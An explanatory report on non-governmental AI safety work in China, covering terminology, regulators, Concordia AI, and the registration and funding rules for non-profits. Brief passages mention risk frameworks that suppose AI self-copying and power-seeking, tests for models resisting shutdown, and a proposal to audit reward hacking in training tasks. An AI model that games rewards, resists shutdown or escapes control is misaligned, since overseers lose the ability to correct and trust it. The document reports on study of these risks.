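# AI safety and governance work outside government in China

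## What counts as AI safety work outside government in China?

AI safety work outside government in China is the research, testing, policy advice and international dialogue that Chinese organisations other than ministries carry out on the risks of advanced AI. These organisations include universities, large publicly funded laboratories, think tanks, industry alliances, companies that build AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise (a business with a public purpose). Much of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

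The Chinese word for safety also covers much that an English speaker would call security, or even censorship. Hardly any of the organisations doing this work are outside government in the way that a British charity or an American non-profit is.

### Anquan: one word for three kinds of risk

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) uses "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't show which is meant. Chinese documents on AI use the word for three different kinds of risk.

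The risk list that binds AI developers in China puts harm to political and social order first. It comes from standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, released in March 2025. The standards name 31 main risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, found that violations of "core socialist values" came first, including undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), reports that China's Minister of State Security, Chen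 Yixin, also put political security first among six categories of AI risk in a September 2026 essay, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest.

Misuse, such as using a model to make a chemical weapon or attack a computer network, is the category that a British or American tester would recognise at once. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document that Chinese standards-writers issued in September 2024, includes lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons among its risks (Elmgren and Guest, 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*). By then, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab had built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that checks, among other things, whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

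Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The 2024 framework also covers this risk. It does not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence could come first, and made preventing loss of control a governance principle.

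A single test can cover ethics, political content and a model's hostility to humans. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has an AI Safety Benchmark of 400,000 Chinese-language questions. According to Elmgren and Guest, as of August 2024 its social ethics category included bias, public morality and "AI consciousness", which covers "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. Another category, "bottom lines and red lines", included politically sensitive and illegal content. A model could get a respectable overall score by being careful about politics, so the total alone would reveal little about whether the model might resist its operators.

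Sheehan thinks that Chinese discussion of AI safety increasingly refers to the risks that worry researchers abroad. His best evidence is a July 2024 decision of the Communist Party leadership that called for a system to supervise AI safety. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content comes up in a separate section. He infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he acknowledges that it remained unclear which ones. Colville is unpersuaded. He points out that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the CAC's standards, so "safety" in the pledge probably means what it does in the standards, where political security comes first.

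These readings conflict less than they appear to, because Sheehan is interpreting what Party leaders say they worry about, while Colville is interpreting what a developer must test before launch. Colville's point matters more to companies, since they can lose their business now if they break the content rules. SCSP makes much the same observation. But Colville's evidence does not show that Chinese scientists who write about loss of control mean censorship, and their papers are usually specific enough to show what they mean. The meaning of "control" also depends on context. Sheehan notes that when Party leaders spoke for years of "controllable" AI, the context suggested national control over the technology rather than human control over a machine.

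### The state bodies in the background

Four state bodies come up repeatedly. The CAC, a Party organ, oversees content rules and security assessments, and companies must file public-facing models with it before launch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the industry and AI adoption across the economy. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research policy, and its expert committee on AI governance wrote ethical norms in 2021. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework.

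Organisations outside government also take part in TC260's work. CNCERT, a national cybersecurity centre, brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft the framework's second version under the CAC's guidance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks this coalition of regulators, academics and companies may make the document a foundation for later policy.

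### Who works outside the ministries

Many of the best-known figures work at universities. Tsinghua University in Beijing has Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar who advises the government. Sheehan observes that senior academics in China often have more say in policy than their American peers, because they fill the advisory committees while business leaders mostly keep quiet. But their independence is limited. Research priorities stay in line with national goals, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that university presidents are generally Party officials.

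State-backed laboratories are research institutes founded or mainly funded by central or local government. The science ministry and the Beijing city government set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in November 2018, with backing from universities and from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local*. Shanghai AI Lab is its counterpart in Shanghai. Gao Wen, the director of a third laboratory, Peng Cheng Lab, has warned publicly of severe AI accidents, but Elmgren and Guest judge the lab a poor partner for foreigners because of its close military links.

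Government-affiliated think tanks are even closer to the ministries, and CAICT matters most here. It also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as well as universities. New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* calls the alliance "pseudo-official", which seems right for a group of mostly private companies led by a ministry's think tank. The CAC has its own association, the China Cyberspace Security Association. Shanghai AI Lab leads the association's working group on safety evaluation, and most of the big technology companies are members.

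The AI companies are mostly private businesses, and they do their own safety work under the filing rules described above. Concordia AI, the social enterprise, tests other developers' frontier models but builds none itself. It also publishes research and brings experts together. Some people also do safety work informally, as volunteers. One researcher told Sixth Tone that safety research in China had so far relied mainly on self-motivation and unpaid effort, and that scientists needed to know that doing this work would not hold back their careers.

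### Five tests of distance from the state

Organisations can be outside government to different degrees, so one label for each is not enough. It helps to ask who founded the organisation, who funds it, who appoints its leaders, who must approve its work, and whether it can publish criticism. An organisation may be independent of government in some ways but not others. For example, an alliance can have hundreds of private members but be led by a ministry's think tank.

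Concordia AI is the furthest from the state. It was founded by Brian Tse rather than by a ministry. Tse was its chief executive in 2024, when Wendell Wallach introduced it as an "independent Beijing-based organization" on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*. As a social enterprise, it earns at least part of its income, so its independence depends partly on who its customers are. It is also subject to the same registration and funding rules as other Chinese organisations, and it works with the state when that is useful. In March 2024, it and CAICT jointly called for examples of good practice in managing frontier risks.

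Concordia AI publishes criticism, at least of AI developers. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it tracks, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Neither finding criticizes the Chinese government.

Shanghai AI Lab does worse on the first two tests. Shanghai's mayor unveiled it at the city's World AI Conference in 2020, and the municipal government funds it. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's new group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), and his vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNCERT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for security evaluation. This second post matters more than how he became director, because it means the head of the lab helps to write the state's standards.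 The evidence on approval is mixed. The lab's scientists regularly publish technical papers, but when it helped to draft a guide to testing models, the proposal came from Shanghai's branch of the cyberspace administration. Zhou has been free to say in public that safety research lags behind capabilities and needs more money, though that complaint is about the field as a whole and is fairly safe to make.

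CAICT hardly passes the first four tests at all. It sits inside the industry ministry, and its experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's view. An account of work outside the ministries could reasonably leave it out, but it also does work that outside testers do elsewhere. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, which take part largely because a good score helps them win customers. It was inviting companies to register for a new round of safety tests in 2026, according to Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

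The test on criticism separates the three less than one might expect. *AI Safety in China #24*, another issue of Concordia's newsletter, describes a state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models and found most of them poorly guarded against use in cyberattacks, so a body close to the state can evidently still criticize companies. Criticizing the state is different. An article in Lawfare argues that Chinese experts and companies contribute ideas to policy without forming "independent centers of pressure" outside the state-led framework, and none of the examples above contradicts that.

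### From the Beijing AI Principles to late 2026

The first landmark is the Beijing AI Principles of 25 May 2019. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting, and BAAI led the release. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) names Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the academy and an industry league that includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as joint issuers. Most of the 15 principles, such as fairness and informed consent, were standard in ethics codes at the time. More unusually, the last principle in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning machines that match or far exceed people in all areas. Another principle calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The text has no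 means of enforcement, but it put long-term risk into a document backed by China's leading universities and technology companies three and a half years before ChatGPT.

In May 2023 Chinese academics and industry figures, including Zeng, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where China and 28 other parties signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan is careful not to read too much into this. The declaration imposed no new obligations, and Chinese officials had reason to sign whatever they thought of the risks, because they had long feared exclusion from international rule-making.

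Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the same summit, and a group of well-connected Chinese experts began pushing for a Chinese counterpart. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions.

By late 2026, AI safety had reached the top of Chinese politics. Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July and said that AI should "always remain under human control". In September, TC260's framework went into a third version, which contains a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the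 most advanced AI. SCSP judged at that point that China's frontier-risk community was real but had far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

By then, that community was sending its own people abroad. In October, a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to brief technical staff, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced* (Maxwell, 2026). Meanwhile, the Trump administration was considering new disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models.

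## Why are there so few independent AI safety organisations?

Starting a non-profit on AI risk in China usually requires permission from two state bodies, and few donors in the country support such work. Starting a company is easier, but a company needs customers or investors. Foreign foundations can help only through channels that the police supervise.

### Registering a non-profit

Chinese law has three forms of non-profit, and officials call all of them social organisations. Associations have members, foundations hold and give out money, and social service organisations run institutions such as clinics or research centres. Each has its own regulations, which date from 1998 for associations and social service organisations and from 2004 for foundations.

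By default, founders who want to register an organisation must first find a sponsor, which must be a government department in the same line of work or a body that the government has authorised. If the sponsor agrees, they apply to the civil affairs department for registration. The sponsor then supervises the organisation, checks its annual report before the civil affairs department does, and helps to investigate if something goes wrong. Because the sponsor gets little in return, it is safer for a cautious official to refuse, and founders cannot force any department to agree.

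An association also needs at least 50 individual members or 30 member institutions. A foundation needs at least 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000) in cash, even if it never raises money from the public. The registrar can turn down an association or service organisation if a similar one already exists in the same area and the registrar sees no need for another, so it could refuse to register a second AI safety association in the same city.

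Some groups can register without a sponsor. In August 2016 the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, told civil affairs departments to accept direct applications from certain kinds of organisation, including those that do academic research and exchange in the natural sciences and engineering. A team that studies how to stop models deceiving their users might well qualify, but one that writes about AI treaties probably would not, and plenty of AI safety organisations do both kinds of work. Officials can also consult other departments before they decide on a direct application.

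Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, formed an impression consistent with these rules. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he says that people can set up non-profits in China, but that the range of permitted activities is much narrower than in the United States. By his account, political activism is not allowed, and most non-profits provide services for some familiar social problem. His claims are tentative because he is a visitor reporting private conversations.

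### What the Charity Law changed

ChinaFile's *How are NGOs in China Faring under the New Law?* (2017) reports that the Charity Law, which took effect in September 2016, changed how domestic charities can register and raise funds. The law created a legal status, "charitable organisation", for which all three kinds of social organisation could apply, and it counted the promotion of science as a charitable purpose. Previously, only one class of foundation, many of them with government ties, could appeal to the public for money. Under the new law, any charitable organisation could apply for a fundraising licence after two years.

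In December 2023, the legislature loosened the law by cutting the two-year wait to one year. But it also tightened the law with a new sentence in Article 4, which commits charities to upholding Communist Party leadership, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

The new sentence probably changed less than it seems to, because social organisations with three or more Party members already had to set up a Party branch, and the sponsor system already let officials veto new groups. But the amendment makes it hard for any Chinese charity to call itself politically independent, because the law that gives it its status now says otherwise. An AI safety group that wanted to be known abroad as independent would have to explain this to every foreign partner.

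### Why a group might register as a company

No national law in China defines "social enterprise", so the label does not offer a way around these obstacles. China has no equivalent of Britain's community interest company, a legal form for businesses with a public purpose that restricts what the owners can take out. A Chinese social enterprise is usually an ordinary company, or sometimes a social organisation, that describes itself as one. Some cities certify social enterprises, as Chengdu has since 2018, but certification does not create a new kind of legal person.

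A company registers with the market regulator and needs no sponsor. It can hire staff, sign contracts and take investment from the start, and the regulator will not reject it for being similar to another company nearby. For a small team that does technical research, policy advice and events, this is by far the quickest way to get legal status. Concordia AI, for example, is a social enterprise.

Registering as a company has drawbacks, though. Companies pay business taxes, and donors cannot deduct gifts to them, because deductible gifts have to go through a qualifying charity or a government body. A company has no fundraising licence, so it can ask the Chinese public for donations only in partnership with a charity that has one. The law also does little to protect a company's public purpose, so its owners could drop it and sell advertising instead. Most importantly for AI safety, a company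 would find it hard to receive money from a foreign charity.

### A foreign foundation and five researchers in Beijing

The Overseas NGO Law took effect in January 2017 and put the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in charge of registering foreign foundations, think tanks and other non-profits. These organisations can work in China by registering a representative office or by filing a temporary activity with a Chinese partner. According to EconoTimes, an organisation that does neither cannot carry out or finance activities in the country.

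Suppose a foundation in London wants to pay five AI safety researchers in Beijing for two years. The five have left their university jobs and want to work as an independent team.

The simplest way for a foreign non-profit to fund the researchers would be five monthly bank transfers, but this is illegal if it has no office in China and has made no filing. Article 9 of the law bars such a non-profit from funding or commissioning anyone in China to carry out activities. Article 32 bars people in China from accepting the money, so the researchers would be breaking the law too. In serious cases, the police can detain those responsible for up to ten days.

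The foundation could instead open a representative office and hire the five people through it. It must first have operated abroad for at least two years, and it must find a Chinese department to sponsor it before registering with the police. Each year it must also send the sponsor a plan of the next year's activities for approval. This is a lot of administration for five salaries. Few departments would be likely to agree, because the sponsor would have to answer for a foreign body working on a technology that China's leaders treat as a strategic priority.

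A temporary activity is more realistic. The foundation needs a Chinese partner, which under Article 16 must be a state organ, an official "people's organisation" such as the trade union federation, a public institution (which includes public universities) or a social organisation. Companies do not qualify. The partner files the project with the police at least 15 days before it starts, and each filing lasts for a year at most, so a two-year project needs two. The foundation pays the money into the partner's bank account, and the partner keeps separate books for it. If a Beijing university agreed to this, the five could be paid salaries, but in practice they would be back in the kind of institution they had left, and the university would control the account and could decline to file for the second year.

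The team could act as the partner itself if it registered as a social service organisation, but it would then have to find a sponsor or persuade the civil affairs department that its work was purely scientific.

If the five set up a company, the foundation could not invest in it, because the Overseas NGO Law forbids foreign non-profits to engage in or fund profit-making activities in China. The foundation might try to buy a research report from the company as an ordinary customer, but the police could treat the purchase as a commissioned activity. Article 9 also covers funding in disguise, so a careful foundation would not rely on the distinction. The law does not apply to a foreign AI developer, because it is a business. A team of independent safety researchers in Beijing can therefore take money more easily from a foreign company whose models it tests than from a foreign charity with no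 stake in the outcome.

The foundation could also make a grant to a British university, which could then run a joint project with a Chinese one. Article 53 leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between scientific research institutes, to other rules. This route works only if the British university really runs the project, and it works best for technical research. The five would again need university posts.

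That route also carries a risk for funders at home. In December 2025, Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) publicised an investigation by the consultancy Strategy Risks into two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (a different body from Shanghai AI Lab). The investigation found that the two had written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, and it named MIT, Stanford and Oxford among universities that had worked with laboratories tied to China's surveillance system. A project on preventing loss of control is different from the surveillance work at issue, but a foundation's trustees may not want to have to explain the difference to the press.

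### How much money there is

Chinese donors face none of the limits on foreign non-profits, so a wealthy Chinese patron could in principle do what the London foundation cannot, but hardly any seem to have done so. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes' summary of his argument, the work attracts little philanthropy and offers few established full-time jobs, so people who want to do it independently have nowhere to build a career. The rules for non-profits push the work into established institutions, and commercial safety providers depend on paying customers.

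Corvino also points out that modern Chinese charity is young, and dates its expansion to the aftermath of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. It has grown fast since then. Speakers at an event recorded in ChinaFile's *Chinese Civil Society in 2018* (2018) described the appetite for giving as growing "by leaps and bounds". So where charitable money goes is a bigger problem than how much of it there is.

*Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the data company Yishan Data, has the best available figures on charitable giving in China. It estimates that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in money and goods in 2023. Companies gave 76.58% of it and individuals 22.42%. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or 9.65%.

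The last figure covers all of science and doesn't count AI or AI safety separately, so it doesn't show how much money went to AI safety. It also doesn't show how much went to independent groups. Universities raise money through their own foundations, which are social organisations, so the total could include gifts to a leading university's laboratory as well as gifts to new non-profits. The figures also describe 2023, before most of the recent growth in Chinese safety research. They leave out state research grants and AI companies' in-house spending, which are probably the two largest sources of money for safety work.

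State grants are difficult to add up as well. Chinese papers often acknowledge grants from the National Key R&D Program, a large central government fund, but no central public database lists the amounts. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the other main national source for computer science, lets anyone look up the title and size of its grants. Nobody has published a total for AI safety from either fund, so Corvino's "basically no money" is best taken as an informed observer's description of independent groups, and is little guide to the money available to a professor at Tsinghua.

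The structure of Chinese giving also helps to explain his observation. Companies provide three-quarters of donations, so most fundraising means persuading a company, and companies tend to like causes that nobody objects to. Labenz found Chinese philanthropy "conservative" and "conventional". In the United States, he says, a group with a strange idea needs to convince only one wealthy patron. Redwood Research, an American non-profit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Stan adds that the next wave of funding depends on the stock-market listings of AI companies. Although American safety groups are independent of the state, a good part of their future income therefore depends on the success of the companies they watch.

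### Courses, volunteers and careers

*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a sceptical early account of the field, blamed culture more than law. It was posted in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk write. The post said that people in China respect someone who works extra hard at a job but think it childish to volunteer for a charity, because they assume anyone whose time was worth something would not give it away. It recommended hiring people and paying them. A follow-up, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, called effective altruism, the movement whose donors paid for much early safety research abroad, a "toxic brand" in China. It recommended overpaying good researchers to do something easy to explain, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

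These are one person's generalisations about a very large country, and some have held up better than others. Volunteers did turn up, but the advice about pay looks shrewd, because a commercial company is paying for the kind of research the author recommended. By August 2026, the Chinese AI company Z.AI had made what *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) called a "billion-dollar interpretability bet".

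Culture does not explain the shortage of organisations very well either. The sponsor rule and the ban on direct foreign grants would keep the number of non-profits low even if many people were eager to volunteer. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) describes a deep cynicism about human nature in China and warns that it could hinder outreach on AI risk, but alkjash left China at the age of four and presents the essay as intuitions and anecdotes.

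Some small outreach and training groups do exist. alkjash mentions Thoughts Memo and Babel Translation, which bring writing on AI safety and rationality to Chinese readers. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) say in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that they have built one of China's largest AI safety communities. They run courses, and their students often work at Chinese AI companies.

CMLKevin and Sun's plans show what such a group can do without a patron. Companies train models on practice tasks that reward success, and a badly built task lets a model earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the tasks Xiaomi released with one of its models leaked information through the log of changes to the code. They want to place staff inside AI companies to find and repair such tasks, and to publish regular reports on what goes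 wrong. In November 2026 they were asking for research partners and for "investments/donations", although under Chinese law the two kinds of money suit different kinds of organisation.

People who want a career in the field can realistically choose between a university, a state-backed laboratory and a company. 80,000 Hours' careers guide, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, found that the number of organisations doing promising work seemed to have grown since 2018. Its example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had advertised for researchers with experience in interpretability. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They offer a service to those companies and so benefit if the number looks small, but they also talk to the companies' employees. The estimate may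 soon be out of date, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department.

Beijing has also lacked a place where people from different institutions can meet and work. *dorms for ai safety*, whose writer lives between London and Beijing, argues that China still has no central hub comparable to those in London or San Francisco, although Concordia AI and a few newer groups exist. Tsinghua University is trying to provide one. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at its College of AI in July 2026, where speakers named two shared workspaces for safety researchers as their models, Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI. The hub plans to send students abroad and bring in foreign residents. Unlike its models, it belongs to a university, so it doesn't have to find a sponsor, but the university has final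 authority over it.

### Do universities and customers fill the gap?

China has few AI safety non-profits, but it does not need them to produce a substantial amount of safety research. Universities host most of the leading research groups that Concordia AI has identified, and Labenz thinks that Chinese academics took up the subject faster than American academics did. State-backed laboratories add public funding and more computing power than a small charity could afford.

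Paying customers are a weaker substitute. They buy services that help them launch or sell a product, and in China a product must first pass the content rules. A company has much less reason to pay an outsider to test whether its model would resist being shut down, because no regulator requires the test and a bad result would hurt sales. Concordia AI tests for such risks anyway, but customers alone would support few organisations like it.

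Universities also leave some work undone. Labenz observes that professors in China and the United States have usually advanced step by step and try not to seem too odd. He asked one professor who had published many papers on AI safety whether colleagues read *AI 2027*, an American scenario of runaway AI progress that involves a race with China. The professor said it was "too political". In the United States, people with private backing spent years on ideas that academics considered eccentric, and some of those ideas are now standard. A Chinese researcher with an equally unfashionable idea would need a university department's approval to pursue it.

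The gap is widest when something goes wrong inside an AI company. Redwood could investigate OpenAI's agents with a grant from neither OpenAI nor the American government. CMLKevin and Sun would have to be invited into the companies whose training they want to check, and a company that disliked their reports could stop inviting them.

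## What is Concordia AI, and what does it do?

Concordia AI (安远AI, or Anyuan) is a small organisation in Beijing that researches AI safety, advises companies and officials on it, and explains Chinese work on the subject to foreigners. It is not part of a ministry, university or AI developer, which is rare in China. But it has customers in the industry it writes about, and it relies on officials continuing to invite it to their committees.

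### Brian Tse and his colleagues

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive, graduated from the University of Hong Kong, according to Carnegie Council. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government website. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview from autumn 2025, he said he had started in the field about ten years earlier, when he was at Tsinghua University and a deep-learning hardware start-up. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, was causing excitement in China, and Tse was most interested in the questions it raised about governing AI.

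He then went to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group founded at Oxford. He also advised the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit whose members include technology companies. Around 2019, he gave OpenAI outside advice on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He says he founded Concordia AI "around that time" to connect the communities he had worked in. BAAI released its principles in May 2019, so he probably founded Concordia AI in 2019 or soon after.

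His colleagues have similarly mixed backgrounds. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager, has degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University. According to her profile at Oxford AIGI, an Oxford research group where she is an affiliate, she manages Concordia's work with the United Nations, the global AI summits and unofficial expert dialogues. She also helped write the international scientific report on AI safety chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Jason Zhou wrote the Spring 2024 edition of Concordia's main report with Ng and Tse, and Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote most of the newsletter in the second half of 2026. These five produce much of Concordia's English-language output. The whole staff is larger, but the acknowledgement of "the entire Concordia AI team" in the 2024 report doesn't include a number.

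### Legal form, money and offices

In the Spring 2024 report, Concordia AI describes itself as the only certified social enterprise in China focused on AI safety and governance. Certification does not create a separate legal form, so Concordia is probably an ordinary company. The American Bush China Foundation's short profile, *Brian Tse*, calls it a "startup", which is consistent with its being a company.

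In the 2024 report's conflict-of-interest statement, Concordia says that it has no affiliation with any government or political group and takes no money from them. It also says that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The statement doesn't name the clients or give amounts, so readers can't tell how much of Concordia's costs the fees cover. It also doesn't mention philanthropy, so it's unclear whether any foundation has given Concordia money.

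In late 2025 Concordia was looking for a researcher on AI and biosecurity, at a salary of $76,000 to $108,000 (roughly 540,000 to 770,000 yuan), according to *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, an AI-written summary of the post on an effective altruism website. If the summary is right, Concordia can pay professional salaries in a field where independent researchers are supposed to have "basically no money". The listing also suggests that effective altruism still reaches the kind of applicant Concordia wants, even if it is a toxic brand in China, as an early account of the field on LessWrong had it.

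The biosecurity researcher would have to spend at least 70% of the year in the Beijing office. Concordia also has staff in Singapore. Its undated advertisement, *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, describes a "growing presence" there. That post involves work with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, and requires spending at least half the year in the city. Concordia has since published a report on AI safety in Singapore.

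Concordia's stated mission is to see that AI is developed and deployed safely and in line with "global interests". In 2023 and 2024 it listed its work as advice on safety and governance in China, support for Chinese researchers entering the field, and international cooperation. By autumn 2025 Tse was describing the work as standards and policy, direct collaboration with AI laboratories, and international dialogue. He was speaking loosely, but the change suggests that Concordia had moved from persuading people to take up AI safety to helping institutions write their rules.

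### The newsletter and the reports

Concordia AI's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, started in the second half of 2023. By May 2024 it had over 700 subscribers, from AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the press. Concordia planned an issue roughly every two weeks but has averaged one every five or six weeks, publishing the thirty-first numbered issue on 29 October 2026. It also publishes special editions and longer analyses between numbered issues. The pace has picked up, with four numbered issues in the seven weeks to the end of October 2026, on subjects such as China's proposed export controls on AI and the talks between China and the United States.

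The early issues kept news apart from interpretation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* covered a May 2023 speech in which Robin Li, the head of Baidu, warned about losing control of advanced AI. Concordia believed he was the first chief executive of a major Chinese technology company to do so in public. Concordia also guessed that Baidu might be open to discussing safety with foreign developers, but put this under a separate heading, so readers could tell it was a guess.

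Concordia's largest publication is *State of AI Safety in China*, which had editions in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The latest came with an interactive website. The 2024 edition consists of 107 slides on technical research, domestic and international governance, company practices, expert opinion and public opinion. Readers can check at least some of the claims against Concordia's public databases of Chinese governance documents and safety papers.

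The 2024 edition is fairly careful with weak evidence. For example, in a poll that March by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. Concordia wants foreigners to believe China cares about this risk, so it had a reason to emphasise the result. Instead, it pointed out that more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant in the question.

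Concordia's choice of subject distorts the picture more than its handling of evidence does. It took its definition of frontier AI from the 2023 British summit and partly based its research categories on those of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. It left out military AI and most of what English speakers would call AI security, such as protecting a model's trained parameters from theft. These choices are reasonable for a report aimed at people who work on frontier risks, and they make Chinese work easy to compare with foreign work. But they give work on frontier risks far more prominence than it has in China, where the word for safety also covers content control and data security.

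The reports have influential readers. Tse handed the first edition to other participants at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Concordia then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by American AI developers. Journalists also use Concordia's figures. For example, EconoTimes based an October 2026 article on its count of Chinese safety papers.

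### Work inside China

Less is public about Concordia's advice to AI companies. Tse says it helps leading laboratories and companies develop safety frameworks and adopt good safety practices. The published example, and Concordia's best-known work with a developer, is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab in 2025. It is much harder to establish what Concordia has done for private companies and whether they took its advice.

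Concordia's policy research covers Chinese rules and questions that Chinese developers face. It has long studied how to release powerful models openly. Tse had advised OpenAI on the release of GPT-2, and Concordia later co-wrote the report *Responsible Open-Sourcing of Foundation Models*. In September 2026 it published an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

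Other research explains how Chinese rules work in practice. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI reported that 238 public chatbots and image generators had registered with the government that year, for a total of 302 since the rules began. It described the process as close to a licensing system, because regulators get access to a model before release and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. A reader of the regulation alone could easily miss this.

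Concordia also advises government bodies and takes part in national standards committees, according to Tse. By May 2024 it was deputy chief expert of the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads.

Concordia runs an account for Chinese readers on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. Tse co-edited a book about global perspectives on AI governance for Tongji University Press in Shanghai. To bring people into the field, Concordia organised what it calls China's first fellowship in AI safety and alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

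Concordia AI also takes part in expert meetings. In December 2023, for instance, it chaired the session on frontier AI at a governance conference organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. More recently, it has started testing models, and it runs a public platform that tracks the risks of leading ones. It launched the platform's second version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

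### How a draft law reached foreign readers

Much of Concordia's value to foreigners comes from connecting institutions that seldom read each other's work. A 2023 draft AI law is a useful example because each step is publicly documented.

On 15 August 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, published a model AI law. They hoped to inform the national law the government had said it was preparing. Concordia led the English translation for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, and DigiChina invited other scholars to comment on it.

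Concordia also summarised the draft in the first issue of its newsletter, concentrating on frontier risks. Under the draft, developers would need a government permit for AI products and services on a restricted list. To get one, they would have to employ people who understood human supervision of AI and have technical measures to keep the system controllable. Providers of listed services would also have to ensure that a human could step in or take over at any point. An independent body made up mostly of outsiders would report each year on organisations developing large general-purpose models.

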